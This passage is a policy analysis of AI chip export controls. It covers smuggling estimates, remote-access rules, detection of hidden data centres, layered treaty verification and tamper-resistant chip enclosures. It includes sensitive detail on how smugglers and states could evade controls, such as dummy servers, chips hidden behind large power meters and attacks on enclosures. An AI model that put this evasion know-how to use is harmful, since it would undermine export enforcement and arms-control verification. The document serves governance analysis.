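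Foster's account is second-hand, and Foster wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia's later actions make the account believable. On 30 November Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Three days later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that the tool would help to detect and prevent smuggling. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Nvidia runs tracking on more than 100,000 processors, so it is hard for the company to maintain that tracking may be infeasible.

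A fairer criticism is that location checks on AI chips are untested against deception. Fleet Intelligence shows that the measurements work when customers cooperate, but there appears to be no published trial in which skilled people try to fool such a check, with decoys or otherwise. Nvidia could arrange one fairly cheaply by letting outsiders try to move a few of its chips undetected.

A location check cannot show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass every ping in either case, so rules on remote access need some other form of enforcement. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, but that objection has little force against a check that needs only one quick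 reply a day.

The Act would do little about chips that stop responding to remote checks, because they could keep working. It could not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", but it would not prohibit manufacturers from adding them. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, quotes this clause in response to Nvidia's campaign against kill switches, but overstates it by saying that the bill explicitly forbids them. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce his stricter bill, on operating licences, in the new year.

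## Would an attacker smuggle or hide chips instead?

Someone who wants computing power free of the rules can try to break a chip's protection, buy chips that nobody checks, rent time on chips in another country, use chips made outside the regime, or hide a whole data centre. An attacker who compares these routes will take the one with the lowest combined expense and risk of discovery. Once that is a route other than breaking the chip's protection, strengthening the protection further won't change the attacker's choice.

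Smuggled chips sold in China for roughly 1.5 to two times the manufacturer's price in 2024 and 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. A buyer would have paid $15,000 to $30,000 extra for a $30,000 H100. If freeing a chip costs $1,300, as in the cheap attack on 10,000 H100s, that is less than the markup on a smuggled chip, so better protection is worth having. If it costs $70,000, as in the laboratory attack, this buyer already prefers a smuggled chip with no check, and raising the cost to $1.5 million would not change that choice.

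However, the other routes can become more expensive. In December, a smuggled B300 was quoted at $306,000 more in China than in the United States, so even a fairly expensive attack could compete with smuggling on price. Each route also has limited capacity, so a state that wants a million chips may need all of them, while a reseller who needs 200 can pick one.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

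Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

The study combines two calculations. The first starts from indictments and news investigations, which allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, were diverted. Epoch AI reduces this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, which gives a median of 700,000.

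The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter has been detected, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Even if every allegation were true, the total could be anywhere from 350,000 H100-equivalents (at 80% detection) to 2.8 million (at 10%). The published range may also be too narrow. Averaging the two calculations produced a narrower range than either alone, which is justified only if their errors are largely unrelated. But both rely on news reports, some of which probably describe the same chips.

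Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000, which is a smaller number than Epoch AI's median, but it counts chips, while Epoch AI's median is in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power. An older A100 counts as about a third of an H100-equivalent, and a B200 as more than two.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
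| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | To end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Tavenner's figure fits Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips. It would also fit ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents if someone had mistaken that for a count of chips. The estimates' broad agreement is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

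### Universities, middlemen and dummy servers

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade through public records, describes three routes. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, mostly as part of larger contracts with little-known companies. C4ADS also found 50 shipments in trade data, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The third route is through companies whose owners are hard to identify, such as Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and may have owners with ties to China.

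Public records show very little of the trade. At $30,000 per chip, the 50 shipments would contain about 450 chips, a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the records, and says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

Counting processors brought the Megaspeed case to light. Epoch AI cites press reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 are not necessarily in China. An inspector who asked to see seven processors chosen at random from the import list would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one missing.

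The largest prosecution is *United States v. Liaw*, in which the defendants allegedly showed inspectors replicas of Super Micro servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sold $2.5 billion of servers to a Southeast Asian company that had no room for most of them, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, has pleaded guilty to four counts (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

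The Bureau of Industry and Security stopped shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before the indictment became public in March 2026. Investigators also obtained surveillance footage that allegedly shows Sun and another man moving serial-number stickers onto dummy servers, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). In other cases, US authorities have hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered risky, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters.

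On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a new indictment in the case. It adds a defendant, Shuwei Shao, and alleges that the conspirators also acted for Megaspeed and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Epoch AI counted the Super Micro servers and Megaspeed's missing chips separately, so its documented total is too high if some chips are in both groups. Together, the two groups make up almost 90% of that total.

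### Smugglers had no check to defeat

None of these accounts describes anyone breaking a chip's security. The alleged smugglers deceived people with stickers and dummy servers, because nothing in the chips would have stopped them. In June 2025, CNAS (2025) was still recommending that chip designers add location checks. A March 2026 letter from senators, published by the Office of Senator Cotton, still described such checks as something the Chip Security Act would require. Nvidia's own service was optional throughout the period covered by Epoch AI's estimate.

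Past smuggling is good evidence of strong demand and weak enforcement, but it is almost no evidence about whether hardware checks would work. People who went to the trouble of building dummy servers might well have paid for an attack on the chips if they had needed one.

The weakness is partly due to the supply chain. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that an AI chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that every sale is an opportunity for smuggling. Most of these chips are also made outside the United States, where American investigators have less power to intervene. A compulsory location check could close some of these gaps, but it would also give smugglers their first reason to attack the chip.

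### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese developer who rents chips in Malaysia doesn't have to smuggle or alter anything. US rules generally allowed such rentals when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, and the estimate excludes them.

Renting is also cheap. A training run of 10^26 operations would take one H100 almost 8,000 years, or one B300 about 3,500 years if a B300 is as fast as a B200. At November's American rent of $7.19 an hour for a B300, the run would cost about $220 million. Buying and altering enough H100s to end up with 10,000 working ones would cost about $313 million with the cheap attack and $1 billion with the laboratory attack, before development costs, although the attacker would keep the chips. Fine-tuning a model with 1% of the run's computation would cost about $2.2 million in rent. For most developers, renting would be cheaper than any physical attack as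 long as it was legal.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Exports of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

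CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule requires data centres and exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers, even indirectly. Megaspeed's ownership shows how difficult that can be. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), a CBS News investigation found Chinese-owned companies based in the United States that had leased or sold advanced chips on to companies in Southeast Asia. Hardware checks can't show who is paying for a chip's time, so a customer who hides behind a shell company can rent chips that pass every check.

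### Chips the regime doesn't cover

A state can also use chips that were never subject to the regime. According to Epoch AI, China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 through legal imports and its own production. Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip designed to comply with the export rules of the time, accounted for about 220,000 of these. One percent of the total, equivalent to 12,000 H100s, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about eight months. Even perfect location checks on Nvidia's newest chips could not stop China from completing one such run, though they could limit how many it carries out.

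An international agreement could cover Chinese chips too. Koopmanschap and Barten think a treaty could control new production, because so few companies can make the essential parts. Chip production depends on TSMC, ASML and just three makers of high-bandwidth memory. A secret factory for frontier AI chips is not feasible today, but Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this will change if less advanced chips become sufficient for dangerous models.

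Chips already in circulation are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million might remain unaccounted for. One percent of those would be enough for the 10,000-chip project that chip designers want to stop.

### At what size does a hidden data centre become visible?

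Chips that a state or company doesn't declare still need a building, electricity and cooling. How visible these are depends mainly on size.

| H100-equivalents | Electricity | Visible equipment | Similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or very large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | At most about 30,000 data centres |
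| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; everything fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of other businesses |
| 16 | 0.026 MW, including cooling | Little that stands out | About 943,000 US commercial buildings use this much or more |

The first three rows use Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, and the last uses Parshall's. The threshold for detecting a data centre in satellite images is about 10 MW. In one test, a program searching such images for data centres found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one test and that intelligence agencies may do better.

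Heat can also help reveal hidden chips. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a thermal satellite image with a resolution of 3.5 metres in which a cryptocurrency site's cooling systems and transformers stand out. But the site is one of the largest of its kind in the United States, and nobody was trying to hide it.

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Sixteen H100s with cooling use about as much power as 20 American households, day and night, whereas most businesses use much less at night. Utilities already find loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at what Parshall estimates were 4,000 sites drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

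A more careful evader would put the chips behind the meter of a factory or another large customer. Parshall calculates that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 130 groups of 16 H100s two years, using fast 8-bit arithmetic. If each group had to hide behind a customer using at least five times as much power, there would be about 235,000 possible sites in the United States. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one group within two years. If small groups could also hide behind the very largest customers, that would take about 6,700 inspections a year. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

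These numbers hold only if an inspector who visits the right site always finds the chips. If inspectors found them only half the time, they would need about twice as many visits. A smaller run is harder to catch because it needs fewer sites. For 10^25 operations, Parshall's estimate rises to about 24,000 inspections a year, or 40,000 if the evader can use the largest customers.

Koopmanschap and Barten are much more pessimistic than Parshall about detecting small sites, mainly because they consider international agreements. Parshall assumes that the verifier can trust data from the grid and the meters. That is reasonable when a government is looking for private evaders in its own country, but not when the government is hiding the data centre and controls the utility. It could withhold the records, falsify them, or generate power on the site, a case that Parshall leaves out. Verifiers can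 use satellites without the host's permission, but satellites only work well for large sites.

Even large sites can escape notice if someone disguises them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that 100,000 H100-equivalents could work under the sea, but that maintenance would be extremely difficult and that few companies make the pressure vessels or have ships to lay the cables. Such exotic options look unnecessary, because an ordinary-looking industrial building would attract less attention, since deliveries and staff would seem normal.

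Purchase records and informants can fill some of the gap. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate the buildings that house about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. It warns that it may miss obscure sites below 100 MW, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. At about one kilowatt per chip, a site just under that limit could hold almost 100,000 H100s. Informants are also most useful for large projects. Parshall estimates that one or two technicians could maintain 130 small groups of chips if the sites were close together, though electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something.

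Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because distributed training lets many small sites work as one, while the supply chain for chips is narrow. An operating licence would help, because a hidden chip would stop working when its licence ran out unless the owner also defeated the licence check. But hiding the chip would make that attack safer, since inspectors can't sample chips at random in a building they don't know exists.

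### Six layers of verification, one host state

If each check can be evaded on its own, a verifier can combine several. Baker and colleagues propose six layers and call them "largely independent". A complete version of any one layer should be enough to verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | What it does | What the host state could control |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | The chips, and perhaps the factory |
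| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | Access to the site, and encryption of the data |
| Physical sensors | Meters check whether declared work accounts for the power used | Access to the site |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Surveillance and punishment of staff |
| Interviews | The verifier questions staff and looks for contradictions | What staff know and dare to say |
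| National intelligence | Foreign agencies spy on the project | Counterintelligence |

If each of the six layers misses a violation half the time and their failures are unrelated, all six miss it only once in 64 times, which gives a 98% chance of detection. If there is also a 30% chance that the state has enough control over its site, staff and chips to defeat all six at once, the chance of detection falls to 69%. Adding a seventh layer with the same weakness would raise it by less than one percentage point.

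Some layers are more exposed to such control than others. Taps and sensors can come from a supply chain the verifier trusts, and both sides can examine them before installation, so a state that has corrupted its AI chips has not necessarily corrupted these devices. It could still tamper with them on its own premises unless inspectors had regular access. A state that picks a few loyal people and watches them closely defeats both whistleblower programmes and interviews. Foreign intelligence depends least on the host's cooperation, though watching staff also makes them harder to recruit as spies. Against a determined state, the six layers may offer only about three separate chances of detection: devices at the site, the people who work there, and foreign intelligence.

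Baker and colleagues point out, however, that defeating one layer can expose the cheat to another, because someone has to find the flaw in a chip, alter the hardware or falsify the records, and each of those people might talk. This protection helps most when a violation needs many people. They expect AI to reduce the number of staff that AI development requires, which would weaken it.

A hidden data centre is the hardest test of the layers, because no tap or sensor can measure a building where nobody has installed one. Baker and colleagues therefore add two more methods: tracking each chip from the factory to its destruction, and locking servers to block forbidden work. Tracking is difficult for chips already sold, and locking depends on hardware that can resist tampering by its owner. They treat satellite images and searches for undeclared sites only as supplements, because a determined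 state could evade them. They also expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. A verifier that had to start now would depend mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

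## What if the attacker does not mind being caught?

Whistleblowers, interviews and spies can reveal that a state is secretly breaking the rules, but a state that openly leaves an agreement isn't hiding anything. The detection probability *p* in the condition *pL* > *G* is then already 1, so the state is deterred only if the loss *L* exceeds the gain *G*. A state that expects to win a race for advanced AI before anyone can respond may think it has little to lose. The other parties' protection then depends on how long the state takes to unlock its chips and how many chips survive the process.

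### When does breaking out pay?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models two rival powers that can either keep an agreement or abandon it and race. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each side and winning the race is worth *W*. Losing is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe that harms both sides. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* the chance that whoever defects first wins a race that doesn't, the agreement is stable as long as

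*W*(1 − *d*)*w* < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, defecting is worthwhile only when the first defector has more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%.

These thresholds are probably too high. The model treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, though the paper acknowledges that states would prefer defeat. If losing is worth 0.3, the 74% threshold falls to 68%. A state may also fear that its rival will move first. If the first defector has a 65% chance of winning, defecting first is worth 0.88, which is less than cooperation, but defecting second is worth only 0.47. A state then does better to defect now if it sees more than a 23% chance of its rival defecting first.

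Anything that delays the first defector reduces *w*. Locked chips could do this, provided they delay the defector more than everyone else.

### A second processor inside a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) outlines the most developed proposal for such chips, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A secure enclosure holds an AI chip, its memory and a smaller "guarantee processor". This processor sits between the chip and the outside world, where it can read, encrypt or block data and sign statements about what the chip has done.

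Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 operations. The chips in a cluster constantly exchange intermediate results. Each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to those results, recording how many operations went into them, and the next processor adds its own count. At the end, the developer can prove that the total was below the limit without revealing the exact number. If the parties also want enforcement, the processors can stop once the count reaches the limit.

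The guarantees are flexible because authorised parties can change the rules with a signed firmware update. For example, the processor could block the chip unless its owner installs an update every three months. This requires a clock that the owner can't slow down, and the *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposes protecting the clock from tampering in the same way as the other components.

Ansari points out that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks but is also a single point of failure. He adds that nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose by routing all its traffic through that processor.

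In David Dalrymple's original version of the idea, the chips would enforce the rules entirely by themselves, so no authority would need to know who owned them. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions could not achieve this. A chip can't detect whether its user has malicious intentions, and nobody could justify fully trusting an enclosure before it had been widely used. Their version therefore still needs a register of chips and occasional inspections.

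### Proof about the past, promises about the future

Petrie and Aarne require different enclosures for two kinds of guarantee. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify past use. If a state reports that it did not use its chips in any forbidden run, and inspectors then find that someone has opened the enclosures, they can reject the report. The chips may still work, but the state has lost the credible evidence it wanted from them.

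Evidence of tampering isn't enough to enforce a promise about future use. A state that no longer wants a limit it agreed to last year can cut the enclosures open in public, where the tampering is already obvious. The enclosure must therefore disable the chip permanently before the attacker can remove the rules that limit its use. Erasing only the attestation key wouldn't stop an overt attacker, who no longer needs signatures and can keep computing.

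Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable a chip:

- **Excess voltage.** Capacitors store a charge and release it into the chip when sensors detect tampering. Manufacturers could add this to existing designs.
- **Antifuses.** The chip contains thousands or millions of tiny one-time switches and works only if they are in the right state. Tampering changes them for good. This has to be part of the chip's design from the beginning.
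- **Heat.** A reactive material on the chip's surface ignites and destroys it. This is the most experimental option.

A fourth approach needs no battery. The enclosure's wall has electrical properties that nobody can reproduce exactly, and the device derives a secret key from them. Breaking the wall destroys the key. Losing the key disables the chip only if the key decrypts something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. An attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy of that firmware, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could use it on every chip, which would make the leak a class break.

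The best evidence that strong enclosures are possible comes from the small security modules that protect cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne count four devices with the highest rating under the US standard for such modules, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, though researchers broke an older IBM module. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, and they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

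One threat model assumes that a covert state operation might involve hundreds of people, while a state that breaks a treaty openly might assign thousands of experts to find flaws. The treaty-breaking state could also buy equipment openly and leave broken enclosures unrepaired. Physical tampering is only one of the six types of attack in the model. A stronger enclosure does little against the other five: flaws in the firmware, rules that misclassify a forbidden workload, backdoors added during design or manufacture, hidden links between supposedly separate clusters, and theft of the keys that authorise updates.

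### Heat, cables, repairs and false alarms

An enclosure is much harder to engineer for an AI chip than for a security module. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists cooling and the fast connections between chips as obstacles, because both must cross the protected boundary.

Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and Aarne note that if the enclosure's wall runs between the chip and its cooling plate, it must be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If the wall goes around the cooling plate instead, air or liquid has to pass through it. They suggest forcing air through a metal foam with no straight path for a tool, or keeping the liquid in a closed loop that gives up its heat at the wall. O'Gara and colleagues say that existing tamper protections have not been extensively tested on high-performance AI chips.

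The connections need encryption wherever they leave the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 exchanges with neighbouring chips over Nvidia's fast links would take about 3% of its computing power. Encrypting its traffic with its own memory would take about 11%, which is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure. Encrypting the links between chips is becoming less of an obstacle. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips announced in January 2026, encrypts all the links between them, according to VentureBeat. That encryption protects data from outsiders, but it doesn't stop the rack's owner from opening a chip.

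Repairs are a problem because if technicians can open a device, attackers can too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults accounted for 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Many such faults need only a restart. But even at the American supercomputing centre's low replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have a 28% chance of losing at least one chip in a year. If each chip needed a repair every five years, the rack would need about 14 repairs a year. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips, as solid-state drives include spare memory. Smaller enclosures would waste less when something fails, but they are harder to fit to existing servers.

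False alarms become expensive when each one destroys a chip. If each enclosure misfired once every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 B300s would lose a tenth of its chips in a year, or $1.9 million worth a day. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept extra costs of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with support from the highest level. Keeping the yearly loss to 1% would require each enclosure to misfire no more than once a century. Petrie and Aarne propose letting many sensors trigger the response independently, which makes it harder for an attacker to disable them all but gives each enclosure more ways to misfire.

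### The chips that are already out there

Even a perfect enclosure would not restrain a state that still had enough older chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and that the older generation would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The older chips would therefore remain useful for 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work. If they started now, that period would end some time between the second half of 2030 and the end of 2034. According to Ansari, CNAS reaches a similar total by adding four years for wide use to its own estimate for development.

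The second part of Petrie and Aarne's estimate assumes that the world's stock of Nvidia computing power keeps growing 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, today's chips would make up about a tenth of the total after 2.7 years. If a treaty slowed growth to 30% a year, their share would take more than eight years to fall that far. An agreement that slowed AI development would therefore keep the uncontrolled chips relevant for longer.

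Retrofitting would be faster. One option is to replace the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster, though an attacker could separate such an add-on from the chip more easily. Petrie and Aarne outline a programme costing $10 million to $100 million that could lead to deployment in two to four years if the parts fit existing hardware easily. But its enclosure would only be tamper-evident. They leave an enclosure that could stop a state acting openly to a possible separate project, perhaps run by governments with access to classified research.

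Prototypes so far don't come close to that standard. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) mentions a proof of concept that cost less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor, and was not meant to satisfy all the security requirements. By 2025 a prototype was also using detailed power measurements to monitor a chip. A project in the directory of PL Network, a group of technology start-ups, says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere. TamperSec, the enclosure company, was looking for an engineer to design and prototype hardware when jonathan h advertised its vacancies. No one appears to have published a test of an enclosure that disables a data-centre AI chip under attack.

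### How many months would the locks buy?

Suppose a state has 500,000 locked chips, each as fast as an H100, and wants 100,000 of them free, about the size of a frontier developer's cluster. If it works on *r* chips a month and a share *s* of them survive, it needs

100,000 / (*rs*)

months, and uses up 100,000/*s* chips along the way. The rates in the table are only illustrative, because nobody has published real ones. Working on 5,000 chips a month would occupy about 164 machines if each chip took a day, and 50,000 a month would occupy ten times as many.

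| Chips attempted per month | Share that survive | Time until 100,000 are free | Time to finish a run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 80% | 25 months | 6.9 months |
| 50,000 | 80% | 2.5 months | 2.2 months |
| 50,000 | 25% | 8 months | 3.9 months |
| 50,000 | 10% | Never; the stock yields only 50,000 | 6.2 months |
| 50,000 | 1% | Never; the stock yields only 5,000 | 24 months |

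The last column assumes that the state adds each chip to the training run as soon as the chip is free. An enclosure that destroys nine chips out of ten would then prevent the state from assembling its cluster of 100,000, but the state could still finish a run of 10^26 operations in about six months. The enclosure would have to destroy 99 chips in 100 to delay the run by two years. A state with a smaller stock would run out of chips much sooner, so limiting how many chips each state holds may be as useful as improving the enclosures.

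These times start when the state begins unlocking chips in large numbers. It could develop its method beforehand on a few dozen chips, so few that random inspections would probably miss them. If the method exploited a firmware flaw rather than relying on a physical attack, the state might unlock its whole stock within days.

With a simple operating licence, a state could also use whatever time remained on the licence. If it withdrew the day after renewing a three-month licence, 100,000 H100s could finish the run in 29 days without anyone opening an enclosure. A guarantee processor that enforced a limit on training would still block that run until someone broke it. Shorter licences would help too, but would mean more work for honest owners. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering frequent licences to isolated data centres through one-way links, which let data in but not out.

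The other states could use the delay to stop selling chips and spare parts to the defector, impose sanctions, or restart their own training. How soon they can restart training depends on the type of agreement. If chips only report their activity, they remain unrestricted, and the other states can restart as soon as they notice the violation. The defector's lead is then roughly the time they took to notice. If chips enforce the rules, the other states' chips are still locked after the defector has unlocked its own. Those states need either a signed update that releases their chips or their own method of unlocking them.

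For this reason, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects agreements based on verification alone to be more stable in most cases. The exception would be a world in which breaking the rules for a few hours could bring decisive victory or cause catastrophic damage, which the paper did not consider particularly plausible in April 2025. The paper also warns that if a verification-only agreement collapsed, every party would have a large stock of unrestricted chips ready to use for whatever the agreement had forbidden.

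States that can make their own chips can also escape the controls by resuming production of chips without guarantees, but this is slower and gives other states enough time to react.

### Who could turn the chips off?

A chip that can disable itself is also a target for sabotage. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a state involved in the design might add a hidden way to shut down its rivals' chips with a signal or a timer. It might also introduce subtle errors that slow the rivals' research, much as the Stuxnet malware secretly damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

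Petrie and colleagues respond by keeping the mechanism that detects tampering and disables the chip entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This defends well against hackers, provided the finished device matches the design, but it doesn't help against someone inside the building. An intruder could destroy a rack worth $5 million by drilling into the enclosure and setting off the mechanism.

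States that distrust each other could also supply parts that check one another. In one arrangement, two rival blocs each supply a guarantee processor, and the device locks if the processors' outputs differ. Neither bloc can then secretly loosen the rules, but either can stop the chips by changing its own processor's output. With three processors, the device could follow any two whose outputs match.

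Coercion is harder to prevent, because whoever signs licences or updates can threaten not to. The usual reply is to require approval from several states, but that can mean quite different things:

| Signatures needed to keep chips running | Who can cut off a major state | What a state that breaks out can do |
|---|---|---|
| All major states | Any one of the others | Free its own chips, then refuse to sign for everyone else |
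| A majority | A majority acting together | Neither renew its own chips alone nor block the others |
| Any one major state | Nobody, since it can sign for itself | Keep renewing its own chips |

Requiring only one signature gives the best protection against coercion, but then withholding licences can never stop a major state. Requiring everyone's signature gives a defector power over all the states that kept their promises. A majority rule is the most useful against a state that breaks out, but with only three blocs, any two can combine against the third. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes requiring unanimous approval for new rules but fewer signatures to extend the current ones. A defector could still veto any new rules that would release the others' chips.

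If a mixed system needs only a few signatures to extend old rules, some states could also cheat by publicly agreeing to stricter rules while secretly renewing the old ones for their own data centres. Keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs might prevent this, though the details need more research.

A further safeguard would be a minimum level of use that nobody can revoke. A chip whose licence had expired could still work in a small cluster or run models that the parties had already approved. A hospital would keep its systems even if two governments quarrelled. But this would be very hard to build into early versions, and Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could repair a security flaw in the permanent rules without the users' cooperation. The guaranteed minimum would also leave enough computing power for some fine-tuning.

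Manufacturers also worry about sales. Nvidia already opposes kill switches, and foreign buyers have reason to avoid a chip that another government can shut down. The risk may be small enough for a private company to insure. If a B300 had a 1% chance each year of being shut down for good, the expected loss would be $690 a year. But a government that runs its economy or armed forces on such chips can't treat a shutdown as an insurable loss.

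Petrie and colleagues argue that better protection could open new markets, because exporters might be allowed to sell to countries now considered too risky. They also propose creating demand through government purchases and security standards. The export argument is convincing for buyers who can't legally get the chips in any other form. Customers who can already buy unlocked chips would have no reason to switch unless a law required it.
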